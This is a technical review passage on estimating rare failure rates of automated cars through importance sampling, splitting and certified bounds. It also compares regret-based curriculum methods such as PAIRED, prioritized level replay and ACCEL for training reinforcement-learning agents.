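Other studies report far larger gains, partly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues extracted 403,581 lane changes from recordings made in Michigan and described each by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The car they tested had cruise control and an approximation of the emergency braking in a 2011 Volvo. The cross-entropy method shifted the distributions of only the gap and the time to collision, so each weight was a product of only a few ratios.

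They report that their method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than driving, depending on the type of event. For conflicts, in which the tested car comes too close to the other one, the factor was 2,770. Importance sampling contributed only a factor of 16 to this, by reducing the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364. The remaining factor of about 170 came from skipping the driving between lane changes, which plain sampling in the same simulator would also skip.

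Long drives through traffic are harder, because every decision by every surrounding vehicle can multiply the weight by another ratio. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. Their method removes moments that are not safety-critical from the training data. They report that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient while remaining unbiased. They also ran the method on test tracks, where a real automated car drove among vehicles simulated in augmented reality.

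### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for a sampler by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones:

p = P(margin < γ₁) × P(margin < γ₂ | margin < γ₁) × …

The margin is the same as in falsification, and the thresholds γ fall until they reach zero. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, start with 250 simulations and discard the 25 safest. To replace each discarded run, the program copies a random survivor up to the moment it first crossed the current threshold, then simulates the rest with fresh random noise. Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated failure rate is 0.9 raised to the number of rounds, times the share of the final runs that fail. Estimating a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 takes about 59 rounds and 1,500 partial simulations.

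Their test was a four-second motorway manoeuvre in which a car had to get around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles merged. The only randomness was in the car's perception, with errors modelled on those of a real lidar detector. They estimated how often the car broke four traffic rules, again shown per million runs:

| Rule | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
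| Keep a safe distance | 9,100 | 8,800 | 7 |
| No unnecessary braking | 2,000 | 1,500 | practically 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3,600 | 4,700 | practically 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 48 | 350 | 0 |

Averaged over five repetitions, the splitting estimates for the first three rules differed from the reference values by no more than about a third, but a single repetition could be far off. For the rarest rule, splitting gave seven times the reference value, with a spread of 1,800 per million across repetitions. That reference value is based on only about five failures.

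The cross-entropy results were unusable. For the rule about holding up traffic, the sampler produced more failures as tuning went on, but the estimated failure rate fell to 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the sampler had learned to produce a small set of unlikely failures and missed the common ones. This comparison used a neural-network sampler on a problem with many time steps, so it doesn't show that cross-entropy would do as badly on two or three parameters.

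### When the sampler misses a failure region

An estimate of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at least looks suspicious. A sampler can also miss failures and return a number that looks entirely reasonable.

Suppose two separate regions of the parameter space cause crashes, such as tight cut-ins from the left and hard braking by the car in front. Every run in either region ends in a crash, and the first region causes 6 crashes per million runs and the second 4. The cross-entropy method has found only the first region. Half of its runs now fall there, and only one in 100 million falls in the second.

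With 100,000 runs, the sampler has a 99.9% chance of never drawing from the second region. In that case, if its weights are constant within the first region, the estimate is about 6 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.96 to 6.04, while the true rate is 10. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, one crash from the second region gets a weight of 400 and adds 4,000 per million to the estimate. The average over all cases is exactly 10, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost every tester who uses it will get an estimate that is too low and a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true rate.

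Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen even in one dimension. In their example, a failure occurs when a standard normal variable is very high or very low, and the sampler is centred on the high failures. If failures start at +4 and −4, the true rate is about 63 per million. A sampler centred on +4 falls below −4 less than once in a thousand trillion draws, so the estimate settles at half the true rate. The error computed from the sample stays small because the sample contains no low failures.

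Another test used a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions fixed the problem, but a tester has to know or guess that there are two regions. Splitting also gave estimates 30 to 40% too low, so it doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

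The Interstate 80 results may be a sign that the cross-entropy sampler missed some of the dangerous settings, which would make its estimates too low. For the lidar system, the cross-entropy estimate is below the one from 1.3 million plain runs at three of the four thresholds, and at the 0.19-second threshold the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera system, it is below the plain estimate at all four. This could also be chance, since the estimates for different thresholds share the same runs.

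Taking a tenth of the draws directly from D is a partial safeguard. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single unexpected crash can't dominate the estimate. But in the example with two regions, only 10,000 of the 100,000 runs would come from D, and the chance that any of them landed in the second region would be about 4%.

### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first learns a region guaranteed to contain every failure and then estimates the probability that a sampled test case falls in it.

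The guarantee depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if a setting fails, any setting that is at least as extreme in every parameter also fails. Equivalently, if a setting is safe, every milder setting is safe too, where milder means no more extreme in any parameter. For example, if a car avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² after 2 seconds and again at 4 m/s² after 6 seconds, it must also avoid a crash when both braking values are lower. Under this assumption, each safe run shows that a box of settings is safe, and the method treats everything outside these boxes as a possible failure.

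The boxes leave a jagged boundary with many corners, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Deep-PrAE smooths the boundary by training a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then adjusts the network's cut-off until everything it classes as safe lies inside the boxes. An optimiser then finds the dominating points of the region the network classes as failures, each of which is the most likely setting in its part of the region. The sampler is a mixture with one component centred on each point, so it covers the whole region. Because the region contains all the failures, its probability is at least the true failure rate, so the estimate is an upper bound on that rate, apart from a controlled sampling error.

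If the first runs are uninformative, the boxes rule out little and the bound is still valid but too high. In a test with a ten-step random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. In another test, a car governed by the Intelligent Driver Model followed a lead car that changed its throttle 15 times in a minute. Arief and colleagues say that checking whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million would take about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Their relative error of about 1% for this case is the sampling error of the bound, not its distance from the true crash rate.

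The main weakness is the monotonicity assumption. Arief and colleagues supported it for the car-following test by plotting pairs of parameters, which cannot rule out exceptions in 15 dimensions. It can easily be false in other scenarios. A pedestrian who runs faster may get clear of the car instead of being hit, so a safe result at one speed doesn't show that lower speeds are safe. The method also needs a known input distribution without heavy tails, and each setting must always give the same result. If any of these conditions fails, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

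### Failures of earlier versions

Near misses help less when a simulator reports only pass or fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used earlier, weaker versions of the same agent to guide the search. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would yield only about three falls, too few to learn which starting postures are dangerous. Earlier versions fell much more often, and their results had already been recorded during training.

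Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on this record to predict the chance of failure, f(θ), from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from D, ran the agent on the one with the highest f(θ), and repeated this until the agent failed. For the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. Replaying the postures that had made the humanoid fall in training took about 10,000 episodes to produce a failure, so the predictor had done more than memorize past failures.

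The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate. The program draws settings from D, runs the agent on each with probability √f(θ), and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It uses the square root because the estimate's variance is lowest when the sampling distribution q(θ) is proportional to D(θ) · √fail(θ). Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so the predictor doesn't have to account for how much safer the final agent is overall.

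The predictor f(θ) does have to identify where the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier versions fail in related ways, which may not hold if late training introduces a new weakness. If f(θ) is one in a million for a setting on which the final agent always fails, the program will run only one in a thousand draws of that setting. The estimate is still unbiased, but it has the same problem as the sampler that found one region out of two. A minimum value for f(θ) reduces the risk but requires more runs.

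### How far the estimate depends on the traffic model

Importance weights correct for the difference between q and D, but not for errors in D. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate the distribution of road conditions and other drivers' behaviour. Their recordings also don't show how people react to automated cars.

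Crash rates depend on the tails of the distribution, where recordings contain the least data. Zhao and colleagues modelled the inverse of the time to collision, which is large when a situation is dangerous. An exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted their data almost equally well (the fit criterion differed by 0.23%), and they chose the exponential for simplicity. But the two can differ greatly in the tail, and running more simulations would not show which is right. For example, a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1 puts about 13 times as much probability beyond ten times the mean as an exponential with the same mean.

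Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They model a driver who cuts in as imperfectly pursuing three aims: keeping a gap, keeping a safe time to collision and making progress. Negative parameter values represent drivers who act against an aim, such as by cutting in fast and close. Their sampler was 33% faster than cross-entropy and about 10,000 times faster than plain sampling, and it shows which kind of driver causes the crashes. It can generate behaviour that the recordings lack, but it relies on an assumption about how often such drivers appear on real roads.

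Errors in the assumed frequencies also multiply. In the left-turn study by Corso and colleagues, each major speed-up or slowdown by another car has an assumed probability of 0.001 per time step. If a crash requires two such disturbances and the true probability of each is three times the assumed value, the true crash rate is about nine times the estimate.

A tester can at least measure this sensitivity without running new simulations. If the records include each run's settings, result and sampling probability, the tester can replace D with another traffic model D′ and reweight the runs by D′(θ)/q(θ) to get a new estimate. This works as long as the original sampler drew enough of the settings that cause crashes under D′.

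## PAIRED and the adversary that must build solvable levels

Falsification and rare-event simulation test a finished system. In unsupervised environment design (UED), the system learns from every setting the program picks, so bad choices produce a worse system as well as a misleading score. A crash search can tolerate some unavoidable crashes because engineers can filter them out afterwards, but in training, an agent learns nothing from a level it cannot solve. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to avoid such levels. It adds a second agent, whose results show whether a level is solvable. The method aims for robustness but judges the worst case by regret instead of return.

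### An environment with free parameters

The formal model describes an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. It specifies the possible states, the agent's actions and observations, how actions change the state, the reward, and the discount on later rewards. Dennis and colleagues make part of this specification depend on free parameters, θ. In a maze, θ gives the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. For a simulated robot, it can be a sequence of extra forces, one per time step.

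A UED method is then a rule that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Dennis and colleagues match three such rules to classical principles for decisions in which nobody knows how likely each outcome is:

| Method | Levels it generates | Matching principle for choosing a policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization | Uniform draws from the parameter space | Insufficient reason (Laplace): treat all levels as equally likely and take the best average return |
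| Minimax adversary | The level where the current policy gets its lowest return | Maximin (Wald): take the best worst-case return |
| PAIRED | Approximately, a mixture built around the level where the current policy has its highest regret | Minimax regret (Savage): take the smallest worst-case regret |

They also prove that almost any sensible ranking of policies corresponds to some rule of this kind. The main condition is that if policy A's worst result beats policy B's best, the ranking never puts B above A.

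None of the three methods uses the deployment distribution, so none of them aims at typical-case performance.

### Mazes without a path

In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and an agent that fails receives 0. A minimax adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's average return, so it is at most 0. The adversary can reach this maximum by walling off the goal, which takes only two blocks if the goal is in a corner. The agent's return is then 0 whatever it does, so reinforcement learning can't improve its behaviour. The adversary can't improve its reward either, so it keeps building such mazes.

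Impossible levels also make it hard to compare policies. Suppose that policies A and B each play three mazes, with a return of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing:

| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 (no path) | Worst return | Highest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |

Maximin ranks A and B equally because both have a worst return of 0 in Maze 3, which has no path. Adding a hundred more mazes that only A can solve wouldn't change this. Both policies have zero regret in Maze 3, so it doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, which is A.

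Maximin can even select the worse policy. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on one level and −1 on the other. No policy can succeed on the level where the second policy scores −1, but maximin still selects the first, which fails on both levels, because its worst score is higher.

A uniform average would have chosen A in the three mazes, but it can rank a policy that fails a level above one that succeeds on every level. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. A reliable policy scores 75 on every level. Each of five specialists scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, which differs for each specialist. The specialists average 80, so they beat the reliable policy on the uniform average. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy, whose highest regret is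 25, compared with 100 for a specialist.

Under any deployment distribution over the levels, the five specialists' average scores have a mean of 80, so at least one specialist has a higher average than the reliable policy. Minimax regret gives up some average score to avoid failures, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces automatic environment design for language models back to PAIRED's regret game, but some recent systems still use a minimax adversary. One is *COvolve* (2026), in which language models generate both the environments and the policies. The paper suggests using regret in future work to avoid unsolvable levels.

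### The training loop

PAIRED trains three neural networks together: the adversary, the protagonist (the agent that the researchers actually want) and the antagonist (the second agent, which is on the adversary's side). In the maze experiments, each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 × 13 tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that maze, seeing only a 5 × 5 patch of it at a time.
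3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the adversary's reward is 0.7. In a maze without a path, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary.

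Using the antagonist's best episode instead of its average brings the estimate closer to true regret. For example, if both agents solve a maze half the time, with a return of 1 for success, the expected difference between their average returns is 0. But if some policy always solves the maze, the protagonist's true regret is 0.5. With four episodes each, the antagonist's best return averages 0.94, which gives an average estimate of 0.44.

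The bonus for speed also affects which mazes the adversary builds. If the protagonist fails both a short maze and a long one, the antagonist earns more reward on the short one, so the adversary does too. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one, so the difficulty should rise during training without anyone setting a schedule.

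### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that solves every solvable level, under three conditions:

- Every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max.
- The gap between the classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread within either class.
- A single policy exists that succeeds on every level where success is possible.

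On every level, the policy in the last condition has a regret smaller than the gap. Its regret is at most the spread among successes where it succeeds, and at most the spread among failures where no policy can succeed. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

The reward in the maze experiments doesn't meet the condition on the gap. Successful episodes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy could fail one long maze, where the best possible return is 0.2, and play every other maze perfectly, so its highest regret would be 0.2. Another policy could solve every maze but be slow enough on a short one to have a regret of 0.5 there. Under minimax regret, the policy that fails a maze would rank above the one that solves them all.

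Randomness in the policy causes a similar problem. In the example with five levels, a policy that picks a specialist at random for each episode averages 80 on every level. Its regret is 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25, but it fails one episode in five. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that each policy either always succeeds or always fails on a given level, but the policies in these experiments choose actions partly at random.

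The requirement for a single successful policy can also go unmet when an agent can't tell which level it is in. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require different turns. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent can do no better across both than guess, for an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. In their example, regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore ends up building only the T-shaped mazes, where the agent can't improve, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the T-shaped mazes and then playing a new regret game over the remaining levels.

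### What an equilibrium guarantees

The success theorem describes an ideal decision rule, and a second theorem connects that rule to PAIRED's three networks. Under the second theorem, the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. The three networks must be at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The antagonist and the adversary must also be a joint best response to the protagonist, meaning that they couldn't increase regret even by changing the antagonist's policy and the level together. Dennis and colleagues prove this by treating the antagonist and the adversary as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist.

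Without the joint best response, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Regret can't be positive at an equilibrium, because the protagonist could copy the antagonist and reduce it to zero. If the antagonist did better on any level, the adversary would switch to that level and make the regret positive, so no such level can exist.

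This is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested PAIRED in mazes where a locked door can block the way and the agent must first fetch a key. If neither agent can use a key, both fail any maze that requires one, and the adversary gets no reward, just as it would for an unsolvable maze. The adversary therefore has no incentive to build mazes that require keys, and neither agent practises with them. This can be an equilibrium, because no player would gain by changing its strategy alone, but the protagonist would still fail solvable levels that require a key.

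In the experiment, PAIRED's protagonist did extremely poorly on hand-designed mazes that required the key. A low regret estimate from PAIRED is therefore evidence that the protagonist performs about as well as the antagonist, but not that it is robust.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

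### Tests in mazes and on a hopping robot

PAIRED's mazes started with short paths and few blocks and became more complex during training. The protagonist learned to solve mazes with longer paths than agents trained on random or minimax levels could solve.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on new mazes without further training, using five random seeds per method and ten trials per seed. All three methods transferred well to mazes that differed from the training ones only in the number of blocks, although minimax was weaker with 50 blocks. The methods differed more on two harder mazes, Labyrinth and Maze. Labyrinth is a spiral, and Maze has dead ends that force the agent to turn back.

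| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Random levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials spread across only five separately trained agents, so 18% is nine successes. People designed the harder test mazes by hand, so the scores measure transfer to a few difficult levels. They don't measure typical performance, or robustness over the whole parameter space, because nobody searched that space for the levels where each agent does worst. The researchers also tuned the methods on validation mazes that included a different labyrinth and a different maze with dead ends, so the final tests were less unfamiliar than "zero-shot transfer" suggests.

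A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints at every time step, and in PAIRED the antagonist's robot received the same torques. To make minimax training feasible, the researchers first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 training iterations. After that, the minimax adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. PAIRED's agents also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction. This is good evidence that regret works better than minimax here, but the experiment did not compare PAIRED with random torques.

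### Later comparisons with random levels

PAIRED's advantage over random levels has held up less well. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the random mazes in the 2020 study had at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED could place 50, so the two methods drew from different parameter spaces. When both could use 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than random levels, because random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to train a capable agent.

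Jiang and colleagues ran their main comparison with 25 blocks for every method, because most test mazes became too easy with 50. They also trained agents to drive a simulated car on tracks defined by up to 12 points and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits:

| Training levels | Average score on eight test mazes | Average return on 20 circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.4 | 341 |
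| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |

The minimax adversary scored 0.0 on the mazes. PAIRED took about 160 hours to train for 250 million steps in the mazes, compared with 40 hours for random levels.

In the car-racing experiment, the adversary found simple tracks that the antagonist happened to drive better than the protagonist. These tracks could give it as much reward as difficult ones, since its reward depends only on the difference between the two agents' returns. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that after 5 million training steps the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. An ideal protagonist would copy the antagonist at this point, but reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps and may not reach the antagonist's policy.

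Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED), which adds replay to PAIRED by storing high-regret levels and reusing them. Both agents play each new level so that the program can score it, but they learn only from stored levels. REPAIRED has the same guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED, but it isn't guaranteed to reach one either. It did much better than PAIRED in both experiments, but not better than random levels.

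### Why the adversary is hard to train

The paper *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) calls the difficulty of training the adversary the "Achilles' heel" of methods like PAIRED. The adversary receives a single reward only after finishing a whole maze, which makes it impossible to tell from the reward which of its many choices helped. Both agents also keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. Mediratta and colleagues found that the adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs early in training. When it could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

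A regret reward also doesn't help the adversary find its first solvable levels. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that went through the maze tile by tile, placing a block, the agent, the goal or nothing on each. With this adversary, the protagonist learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the version they finally used. They suspect that an untrained adversary choosing this way builds mostly impossible mazes. These all earn zero reward, so the adversary can't learn which change would make them solvable.

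Mediratta and colleagues improved PAIRED with two changes. An entropy bonus rewards the adversary and both agents for keeping their choices varied, and behavioural cloning trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. With 25 blocks, they measured the average success rate on 12 test mazes:

| Version | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| With imitation only | 0.18 |
| With the entropy bonus only | 0.45 |
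| With both | 0.59 |
| Best replay method | 0.64 |

In car racing, the entropy bonus combined with imitation in both directions beat the replay method.

The effect of the entropy bonus suggests that PAIRED did poorly in 2021 partly because of how Jiang and colleagues tuned it. They tried bonuses of up to 0.01 for the adversary and chose zero, whereas Dennis and colleagues had used 0.1 in their transfer tests. But in the 2026 tests by Mead and colleagues, PAIRED did about as well in ordinary mazes as training on random levels.

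## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, estimates how much the agent could still learn from each, and replays those with the highest estimates. Unlike PAIRED, it doesn't train an adversary. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. The original PLR was meant to improve average performance on unseen levels. ACCEL and a later version of PLR, called robust PLR, aim for robustness, meaning low worst-case regret.

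### Scoring and replaying random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed the method for games that build each level from a random seed. The program needs no control over the generator, only the ability to load the same level again. Before each episode, it decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it gives the level a score and notes the time. It then chooses replays with these probabilities:

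P(i) = (1 − ρ) · S(i) + ρ · A(i)

S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

A(i) = (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The number of episodes so far is c, and cᵢ is its value when the agent last played level i. The setting ρ controls how much a level's age counts, and a smaller β concentrates replays on the top ranks. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, three levels could have these probabilities:

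| Level | Score rank | Episodes since last played | S | A | Replay probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 2 | 55% | 4% | 39% |
| Y | 2 | 8 | 27% | 16% | 24% |
| Z | 3 | 40 | 18% | 80% | 37% |

Level Z has the lowest score but comes up almost as often as X because the agent hasn't played it for a long time. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 in most of their experiments. Those values would make the probabilities 90% for X, 2% for Y and 8% for Z.

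The formula includes an age term because scores go out of date. Z may have a low score because the agent always failed it, but the agent may since have learned enough to succeed sometimes. Replaying Z is the only way to detect this. In the experiments, PLR beat uniform sampling only when the formula included both terms.

The original score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. These errors are small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, because it learns to expect the result. They are largest on levels it solves only sometimes, so the score favours much the same levels as learnability does.

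The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, with 200 training levels per game. On unseen levels, PLR raised the average return 28% above uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. A method that alters the agent's input images gave a 30% gain alone and a 76% gain when combined with PLR. These figures measure typical-case performance if each game's level generator counts as the deployment distribution.

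PLR also selected harder levels as training went on, although it was given no information about difficulty. In one set of grid mazes, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on new mazes than agents trained on levels drawn uniformly from the full set of roughly 4 billion.

### Why robust PLR trains on less data

Jiang and colleagues introduced robust PLR, a version of PLR, in their 2021 study of replay and PAIRED. The agent still plays new random levels so that they can be scored, but it learns only from replayed ones. Robust PLR stores levels in a fixed-size buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new level can replace the one with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score.

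The reason for discarding data comes from a game with three players. A curator picks the levels with the highest regret and supplies a share p of the training levels. A generator supplies the rest at random, and the agent maximises its average return on the mixture. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the players reach an equilibrium and returns lie between L and H, the agent's worst-case regret is at most

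2(H − L)(1 − p)

above the lowest achievable value. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. With p = 1, it is zero and the agent's policy is a minimax-regret policy.

Their proof includes an example in which the random levels do harm. With numbers filled in, four policies have these returns:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of many other levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
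| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

An agent that picks A or B at random has a regret of 0.5 on levels 1 and 2 and 0.3 elsewhere, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. An agent that picks C or D at random has a regret of 0.7 on levels 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere. The curator picks levels 1 and 2 in both cases.

If half the training levels come from the curator and half are random, the agent earns about 0.25 by mixing A and B and 0.30 by mixing C and D. It therefore settles on mixing C and D, which has the higher worst-case regret. If it trains only on the curator's levels, it earns 0.5 by mixing A and B and 0.3 by mixing C and D, so it settles on mixing A and B.

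Reducing worst-case regret lowers average return here, as it did in the example with the five specialists. On uniformly drawn levels, A and B have an average return near zero, while C and D average 0.3.

The guarantee also assumes that the curator knows the true regret of every possible level, but the buffer contains only levels that the generator has drawn. Jiang and colleagues don't prove that training will reach an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* takes a step towards such a proof, using a method that adjusts the probabilities of a fixed set of levels by gradient ascent, with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Under some assumptions, training approaches a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain much from small changes. The experiments drop some of those assumptions because enforcing them worsened the results.

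In the maze tests with 25 blocks, PLR solved 50% of episodes on average and robust PLR solved 60% after the same number of steps, compared with 40% for training on random levels. Robust PLR made half as many updates as PLR. With as many updates as PLR, it solved 70%, a statistically significant improvement. On the Formula One circuits, robust PLR also beat PLR while making half as many updates.

The restriction may not always help. *Craftax* (2024) says the gain is limited to some domains, and *An Optimisation Framework* notes that replay methods tend to work best when agents also train on some unfiltered random levels.

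### Two stand-ins for regret

A large prediction error can mean that the agent did worse than expected, which isn't evidence that it could do better. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced the original score with two estimates of regret. Both use V(sₜ), the agent's prediction at time t of the return still to come. The prediction error at one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. Positive value loss adds up these errors from each step onwards, keeps only positive totals, and averages them over an episode of T steps:

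positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ, 0)

The setting λ reduces the weight of errors further ahead. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent got from that step onwards minus the return it predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest return that the agent has ever had on the level, R_max:

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Suppose that success earns 1 at the end of an episode, that γ and λ are 1, and that the agent always predicts its true average return. Over many episodes, the two scores would then be:

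| Level | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy can succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some policy always succeeds, the agent never does | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some policy always succeeds, the agent does half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Success is a coin toss whatever the agent does | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both scores miss the level with the highest regret, because nothing in the agent's own experience shows that success is possible. Both also reward the coin toss, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. In this idealised case, positive value loss equals learnability.

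Positive value loss depends on what the current policy achieves, so it can miss improvements that the policy never tries. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest return achieved so far on the level, which helps if the agent has since forgotten how to solve it, but a single lucky episode can keep the score too high. Errors in V affect both scores, and Rutherford and colleagues found that both scores track regret poorly in practice.

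A score from one episode is also noisy. On the half-solved level, positive value loss would be 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library for these methods, restarts the same level when an episode ends early, so a score can use several episodes.

### Editing levels in ACCEL

In a large parameter space, few random draws match the agent's current ability, and PLR can't build on a good level once it has found one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) to deal with both problems:

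1. Fill the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Choose a level to replay and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few random edits to a copy, for example by adding or removing blocks or moving the goal.
4. Let the agent play the edited level without learning from it, and compute its positive value loss.
5. Add the edited level to the buffer if its score is high enough, then return to step 2.

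Some versions also keep testing new levels from the generator. ACCEL trains only on replayed levels, so it has the same equilibrium guarantee as robust PLR.

ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly with the parameters, so that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. This isn't always true in a maze, where adding one block can close the only path and reduce the regret to zero. Testing each edited level before training keeps most such levels out of training, since a maze without a path normally gets a low score. The assumption only has to hold often enough for edits to find more useful levels than random draws would.

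The edits can add up to large changes. In one family of mazes, four versions of the agent saved at different points in training could all solve the level from the 27th generation, but only the two later versions got a high return on the level from the 63rd.

### Mutation and selection in crash searches

Falsification programs use almost the same loop. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) changes cars' starting positions and speeds and the timing of traffic lights, adds or removes cars, and combines parts of different scenarios. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first evolves scenarios to contain as many conflicts between vehicles as possible. It then mutates the scenario with the most conflicts until a collision occurs, and records every collision the tested car causes.

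A level that the agent always fails is of no use in ACCEL, because its positive value loss is close to zero, whereas a scenario in which the car always crashes would be a success in a crash search. A useful level may also become too easy as the agent learns.

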